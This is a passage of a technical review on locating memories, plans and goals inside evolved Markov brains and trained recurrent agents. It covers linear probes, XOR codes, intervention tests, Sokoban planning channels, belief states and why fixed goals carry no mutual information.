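Flow complexity also doesn't distinguish copied information from information split between nodes. The diagram has arrows from two nodes to a third if the third is their XOR, but it can also have both arrows if the two are copies and either one predicts the third perfectly. Checking the wiring may remove one of the copies' arrows in a Markov brain but can't in a fully connected RNN. Copies should make a brain more robust, so the overall trend suggests that joint dependence, or the number of nodes in use, outweighed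 any benefit from copying.

The n-back task would separate these possibilities better than block catching. Perfect n-back brains have no room for copies, so any arrows beyond the minimum of 13 come from joint storage. Mutating perfect brains with the same number of gates but different numbers of arrows, from 13 to 22, would show whether splitting information itself makes brains fragile.

Bohm and colleagues also consider why evolution produces complex brains if they are more easily damaged. A complex brain that plays perfectly scores the same as a simple one that does, so the disadvantage appears only in its mutated offspring. Complexity may also be hard to remove once evolved. In brain (c) from the n-back experiment, one gate scrambles a bit with XOR and another unscrambles it. If a mutation turned only the first XOR into plain copying, the output would be wrong half the time. A second mutation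 could correct the output, but selection would usually eliminate the brain before that mutation occurred. Bohm and colleagues also speculate that encrypted information might help a population adapt when its environment changes, but they left this for later work.

### Selecting for smearedness

The 2018 ranking suggested that low smearedness might be desirable, since the least smeared architecture was the most robust. Kirkpatrick therefore tried to steer the evolution of Markov brains by their smearedness S. In these experiments he calculated S as the overlap between nodes within features, and he used three scores:

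| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| High smearedness | $1.10^{\,C-I}(1 + S/S_{\max})$ |
| Low smearedness | $1.10^{\,C-I}(2 - S/S_{\max})$ |
| A target value T | $1.10^{\,C-I}\left(2 - \frac{\lvert S-T\rvert}{\max(T,\,S_{\max}-T)}\right)$ |

The term in brackets ranges from 1 to 2, so smearedness can at most double a brain's score. Correcting one decision multiplies the score by 1.21, so moving from the worst to the best possible smearedness is worth between three and four corrected decisions. Selection could therefore favour a brain that plays slightly worse but has the desired smearedness.

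Over 20,000 generations, brains evolved for either high or low smearedness performed worse than the control group on both block catching and number discrimination. Conflict with the task score may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because the reward for R has the same form and improved performance on both tasks.

Kirkpatrick also tried targets between the extremes (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), with mixed results. In block catching, brains with targets of 4, 6 and 10 finished ahead of the control group. In number discrimination, a target of 6 seems to have given an early advantage, at around 3,000 generations, but it disappeared by the end. Kirkpatrick concludes that the best target depends on the task, and considers the gains too small to justify the extra runs needed to find it.

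The block-catching results don't clearly show a single best value either. If performance peaked at one level of smearedness, a target of 8 should have helped at least as much as 6 or 10, but it was not among the successful targets. With 100 runs per target and small gains, some of these differences may be due to chance.

These experiments rewarded performance, not resistance to damage, although in number discrimination the sensors show random bits during the three-step wait after each number. Because these waits always come at the same time, a brain can learn to ignore its sensors during them, whereas the 2018 test introduced noise without warning at any step. It would be useful to repeat that test on the brains that evolved under opposite rewards, because they have the same architecture but were selected for different levels of smearedness. Comparing brains with similar R and equal scores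 without noise would help separate the effect of smearedness from the effects of wiring, total information and skill at the task.

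## Reading memories and goals out of a trained agent

Searching every set of nodes is practical only in very small networks, so researchers who inspect larger agents usually start with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of node values, fitted to predict a chosen feature. For a network with nodes $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The researcher records the nodes' values at many moments and labels each moment with the true value of the feature. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on part of the recording and tests them on the rest. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe outputs yes when the sum exceeds a threshold. The probe is separate from the network, so its accuracy shows what an outside observer could work out from the nodes.

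### Which kinds of storage a probe can find

A linear probe can find information too weak to notice in any single node. Suppose 100 nodes each average 0.2 when a stored bit is 1 and −0.2 when it is 0, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one node matches the bit 58 per cent of the time, which provides about 0.02 bits of information. The sign of the sum of all 100 nodes matches it 98 per cent of the time.

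An XOR pair defeats the probe. In brain (c) from the n-back experiment, output o5 is the XOR of nodes m2 and m7. Each node is uncorrelated with o5 and with the other node, so a least-squares fit gives both a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 every time. Choosing the weights in some other way doesn't solve the problem. To get all four cases right, a threshold rule would have to satisfy

$$b \le 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad w_7 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + w_7 + b \le 0$$

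Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_2 + w_7 + 2b > 0$, while adding the first and last gives $w_2 + w_7 + 2b \le 0$. No weights can satisfy both. A straight-line threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering yes whenever at least one node is 1.

| How the network stores the feature | Inspecting single nodes | Linear probe | Testing sets of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
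| In one node, or as copies | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| As faint traces in many nodes | Finds only traces | Finds it | Finds it only in large sets |
| As an XOR pair | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it in the pair |

Adding the product of each pair of nodes as an extra input lets the probe compute the XOR $o_5 = m_2 + m_7 - 2m_2m_7$. A network with 128 hidden nodes has 8,128 such products. A small neural network can also serve as the probe, since it can learn XOR without the added products.

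In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used linear and nonlinear probes on GRU agents with 128 hidden nodes. Each agent had to steer a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. The agent saw all the symbols and chose about half of them, while the rest were random. It earned a reward if the machine finished in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns the reward if the final count is even. The agent never saw the state but could work it out from the symbols.

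Allchin tested 153 randomly generated automata with five training runs each. In 106 of them, the linear probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The nonlinear probe also fell short in 103 of those 106, so few of the failures can be explained by the state being stored in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. This is some evidence that GRUs trained by reward seldom store a task's state in XOR-like codes, though a nonlinear probe can fail to learn a code that is present.

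A probe's weights don't reliably show where a network stores information. If two nodes hold identical copies of a bit, the probe predicts equally well with all the weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each. A penalty on large weights can favour one of these solutions, but that preference comes from the penalty, not the network. A probe may also give weight to a node that merely correlates with the one the network uses.

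### High scores that mean little

A probe can score highly whether or not training has produced a useful representation. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an example from a maze in which an agent has to reach a given location. A nonlinear probe for the distance to the goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation, and equally well on the goal's raw coordinates and on a random transformation of them. Any code that preserves the goal's identity also determines its distance, and a strong enough probe can learn the conversion.

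One control is to train the same probe on the agent's raw input. If the probe does as well on that input, the network may have contributed nothing. Another is to vary the size of the probe, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does for the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. A two-layer probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time and its next seven moves 3.8 per cent of the time. If the probe had been solving the navigation problem itself, larger probes should have done consistently better, but a four-layer probe did not.

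The comparison with chance in that experiment is less convincing. Random guessing among four moves gets seven in a row right about 0.006 per cent of the time, but an agent that often keeps moving in the same direction is much easier to predict than one that moves at random. A probe that sees only the last few moves would be a better baseline.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a fair and accurate probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. Likewise, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that decodable information about a later event may reflect anticipation or serve the current prediction without being part of a plan.

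To test whether a network uses the information it holds, a researcher has to change that information and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Knockouts, such as those Hintze and colleagues applied to relay nodes, remove everything a node holds. Other methods remove only the information that a linear probe can read, so they would not remove information encoded in the XOR of two nodes.

In an interchange, the researcher replaces part of the network's state with the corresponding part from another trial. This can work on an XOR pair even if the researcher doesn't know the code, as long as the replacement includes both nodes. If both m2 and m7 come from the other trial, the output follows that trial's bit. If only m2 does, the output changes half the time regardless of which bit the other trial stored, which looks like general damage.

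When an edit appears to succeed, the main alternative explanation is that it caused general damage to the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to have a different effect from no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also requires the effect to last, because a real change to a recurrent network's memory should alter later steps as well as the immediate output.

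In Allchin's agents, information that a probe could decode did not always affect the agents' choice of action. In one task, the final three symbols had to be 101. The probe could read the automaton's state well, but the agents controlled the automaton poorly. Allchin edited the hidden nodes along the direction in which the probe read the state, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one appropriate for the new state. Across five training runs, it did so in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, the edit did no better than a random one.

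Allchin rightly doesn't conclude that those two agents made no use of the state, though that is possible. If a network keeps a second copy of the state that the probe doesn't read, editing the first copy may change nothing. A failed edit is therefore ambiguous in networks with a lot of overlap between nodes, and the evolved RNNs scored highest on overlap.

### Plans in recurrent Sokoban agents

The most detailed test of these methods on a recurrent agent uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. Its memory is a stack of three LSTM layers arranged as grids. Each layer holds 32 values, called channels, for each of the board's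 64 squares, for a total of 96 channels and 6,144 cell values.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two features of each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each feature could be one of four directions or "never". Each probe read only the 32 values at one square in one layer, so with five possible outputs it had 160 weights. These probes predicted both features far better than probes that read the board itself. Including the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the predictions.

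The plan for a square is therefore stored at that square, but the wiring encourages this because each gate reads only a small neighbourhood and the same weights apply everywhere on the board. Within a square, the gates read all 32 channels, and the probes don't show how many of those channels matter.

To test whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the state at squares along the short route, and added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

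| Layer | Agent takes the long route: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box takes the long route: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the decoded plans affect behaviour over many steps. The control for the agent's own route is less convincing than its average suggests. In layer 3, the five untrained probes succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded more than half the time. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The box result in layer 3 doesn't have this problem, because untrained probes almost never worked there.

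The test levels were also simple. Bush and colleagues designed 25 of each kind and produced the rest of the 200 by rotating and reflecting them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that most of these levels don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on hard levels instead.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dispensed with probes. They inspected all 96 hidden channels of another agent with the same architecture and found that many could be read directly. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the plan:

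- 20 for the movement of boxes
- 10 for the movement of the agent
- 29 that combine several directions

Of the other 37, eight held only the next action and eight held the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. The remaining 21 had no clear meaning.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased the channels' memory of earlier steps without silencing the channels, by letting the network recompute their values from the current observation. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differed in size, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

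The plan is thus distributed over more than half the channels, and few of them seem to be redundant. Erasing 63 per cent of the path channels in the last test did 72 per cent of the damage. If the channels were largely interchangeable, the 22 left intact should have preserved most of the performance. The channels for different directions hold different parts of the plan, so losing one part can spoil the whole route.

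Direct edits to the channels also worked better than edits based on probes. Across 10,000 moves, changing the box-movement channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for probe-based edits. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pool the next action succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence about plans, because those channels feed the output almost directly.

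Some of the memory moves between channels while the agent plays. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, a long-term channel stores the second move well in advance. After the first box has crossed, the information moves to a short-term channel for the second box's direction. A probe fitted only to the short-term channels would miss the second move until shortly before it happened. Taufeeque and colleagues did most of this analysis on one network, but they found the main mechanisms in four other independently trained networks.

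### Belief states in learned memory

In Sokoban the whole board is visible. When part of the world is hidden, the ideal summary of an agent's past is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state. In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it before opening one. Suppose each sound comes from the correct door 85 per cent of the time. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After two it is 0.97, and after one from each side it is back to 0.5.

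*Echo of Bayes* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that, in two environments, probes closely reconstructed the true belief states from the hidden nodes of trained recurrent networks. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports a related result: networks without tanh or gates between steps learned low-dimensional representations of the probabilities of hidden states.

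A belief state can be decoded from a network's memory even if the memory consists of something else, such as a record of every sound in order. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted mappings from the network's state to the belief state and back. For a network that stored every sound, the first mapping would work but the second would fail, because a belief of 0.5 could come from left then right, right then left, or no sounds at all, and the network would have a different state for each.

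Kuo and colleagues also measured how much reward the agent lost when they replaced its original state with a mapped one. This is close to an interchange, because the network has to produce its output from the substituted state. They compared whole layers rather than individual nodes, so their results describe what a layer holds but not how many nodes are involved.

Agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward had states closer to the ideal beliefs than ordinary recurrent agents trained on reward alone. This held across a wide range of tasks, even when both kinds of agent behaved optimally. As with the four perfect n-back brains, behaviour didn't determine the form of storage. The difference can't be attributed to a single change in training, because the predictive agents gained a prediction objective and the reward signal also stopped shaping their memory directly.

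### What a failed search shows

A search for an agent's memories can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong features. In the block-catching task of Bohm and colleagues, the agent had to catch three of the six equally common combinations of size and direction. Suppose an agent stores only one bit, which is 1 if the block should be caught. This bit provides 0.67 of the 1.58 bits needed to know the size, and 0.08 of the one bit needed to know the direction. With a threshold of one half, fragmentation analysis would return −1 for both features. An experimenter who tested only size and direction might conclude that the agent remembered neither and acted by reflex. Testing for "to be caught" would reveal the full bit in a single node.

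Testing all the hidden nodes together can rule out one feature at one moment, because if the complete state has no information about size, no part of it does. The agent may still keep a record outside the network, in its position relative to the block. There is also no equivalent test for features that nobody thought of. The 21 unlabelled Sokoban channels may hold something that matters, since erasing the memory of the 37 non-path channels still reduced performance.

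Three findings in Allchin's study make its negative result more convincing. GRUs trained directly to report the automaton's state did so perfectly, so the architecture could store it. To test whether the agents had kept a simpler feature that was good enough for the task, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best actions however many steps remained, then scored the probes again. No automaton changed category. Finally, the agents mostly performed badly, reaching 85 per cent of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 automata where the search failed. When an agent performs perfectly, as the block-catching agents did, a failed search is much more likely to mean that the experimenter has overlooked a feature or a place where the agent keeps it.

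### Goals that never vary

The studies of small evolved agents locate facts about the world, such as the size of a block or an earlier input. The closest they come to locating a goal is the feature "this block is to be caught". A node can share information with that feature because it varies from block to block, but not with the rule for which blocks to catch, because the rule is the same in every trial.

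No measure of mutual information between states and features can find such a rule. The mutual information between the state of any set of nodes X and a feature Y is

$$I(X:Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) \le H(Y)$$

because $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, can't be negative. If Y has the same value in every trial, that value has a probability of 1, and

$$H(Y) = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$$

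The mutual information is therefore 0 for every set of nodes, including the whole network, however the network stores the goal. Conditioning on other variables doesn't change this, because $I(X:Y|Z)$ is at most $H(Y|Z)$, which is also 0. The result applies to representation, smearedness and relay information as well as to fragmentation.

Software may not flag the problem when a goal is constant. The threshold condition in fragmentation analysis becomes 0 ≥ 0, so every node qualifies and the goal appears to have a fragmentation of 1. A linear probe would seem even more successful, since it would be right every time with all its weights at zero.

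Two Markov brains could both store a block's size in node m3 and differ only in the gate that connects m3 to the motors, so that one catches small blocks and the other avoids them. If they received the same sensor readings, their hidden nodes could go through identical states. The difference between their goals would be in the gate's table, which doesn't change during a trial.

The Sokoban agent's preference for shorter routes is a real example of a preference fixed in the weights. It lost 0.1 points for every step during training, and it generally chose shorter routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels did not record a route's length. The weights extend each possible route by a few squares at a time, so a shorter route usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing routes. The researchers confirmed this by making the agent take the longer of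 two routes. A probe for route length would not have revealed the preference, because it came from how quickly the network built each plan.

### Making goals vary

Varying a goal between trials with the same agent gives the goal entropy. Kuo and colleagues did this in a task where an agent moves a cart along a track towards a hidden goal at either +1 or −1. The agent has to infer the goal's location from its own position and a noisy signal of its distance from the goal. If both locations are equally likely, the goal has an entropy of 1 bit, and any of the measures could be used to search for it. In block catching, a cue at the start of each trial could indicate whether to catch small or large blocks.

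These designs locate only the part of the goal that varies. The cart agent always tends to go to the hidden location, wherever it is, so this tendency has zero entropy. An agent that evolved to follow a cue may also store its instructions differently from one that always had the same goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

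Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze and checked the agent's choice at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely action changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values to a high number often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

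Editing all 11 channels steered the agent only slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese steered it better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

The search for cheese-tracking channels worked because the cheese moved from maze to maze. The attraction to the corner did not vary, and Mini and colleagues identified no equivalent set of channels for it. They had to create variation by altering a maze so that its highest reachable point on the right was further up. Adding the resulting change in activity to the network made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The change reflects where the corner is, which may be separate from whatever makes the agent go there.

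The other way to introduce variation is to compare agents with different goals. If half of a group of agents catch small blocks and half avoid them, the goal has an entropy of 1 bit across the group, and the gate between m3 and the motors could hold that entire bit. The maze study would partly allow this comparison, since its 15 networks were trained with cheese in corner regions of different sizes.

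Comparing agents creates two new difficulties. Node m4 in one brain doesn't necessarily correspond to m4 in another, so a researcher first has to match nodes by what they do. The researcher also needs several agents for each goal, because with only one, every accidental difference between the agents predicts the goal perfectly, just as a rare pattern of nodes seems to predict a feature in a short recording. A fair test would find a difference among some agents and use it to predict the goals of others.

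Researchers have begun trying to identify an agent's task from its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of networks that had learned to play Atari games. The prompt described the inputs and actions but listed no candidate games. Claude identified three of the four games from the actions that the output weights distinguished and the bytes of the console's memory that had unusually large weights. It relied on what it already knew about the games to recognise what those bytes meant. Because the experiment used one trained network per game, it can't show which features of the weights reliably indicate a task.

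Simple summaries of an agent's weights are unlikely to be enough to identify its memories and goals. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) tests such summaries on networks that play strategies for repeated games, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. The 22 statistics it used, including the number of active nodes, revealed how many internal states a strategy had, but they were identical for tit-for-tat, grim and a scrambled network that played neither. A short behavioural test easily separates the two strategies. After an opponent defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, while grim keeps defecting.
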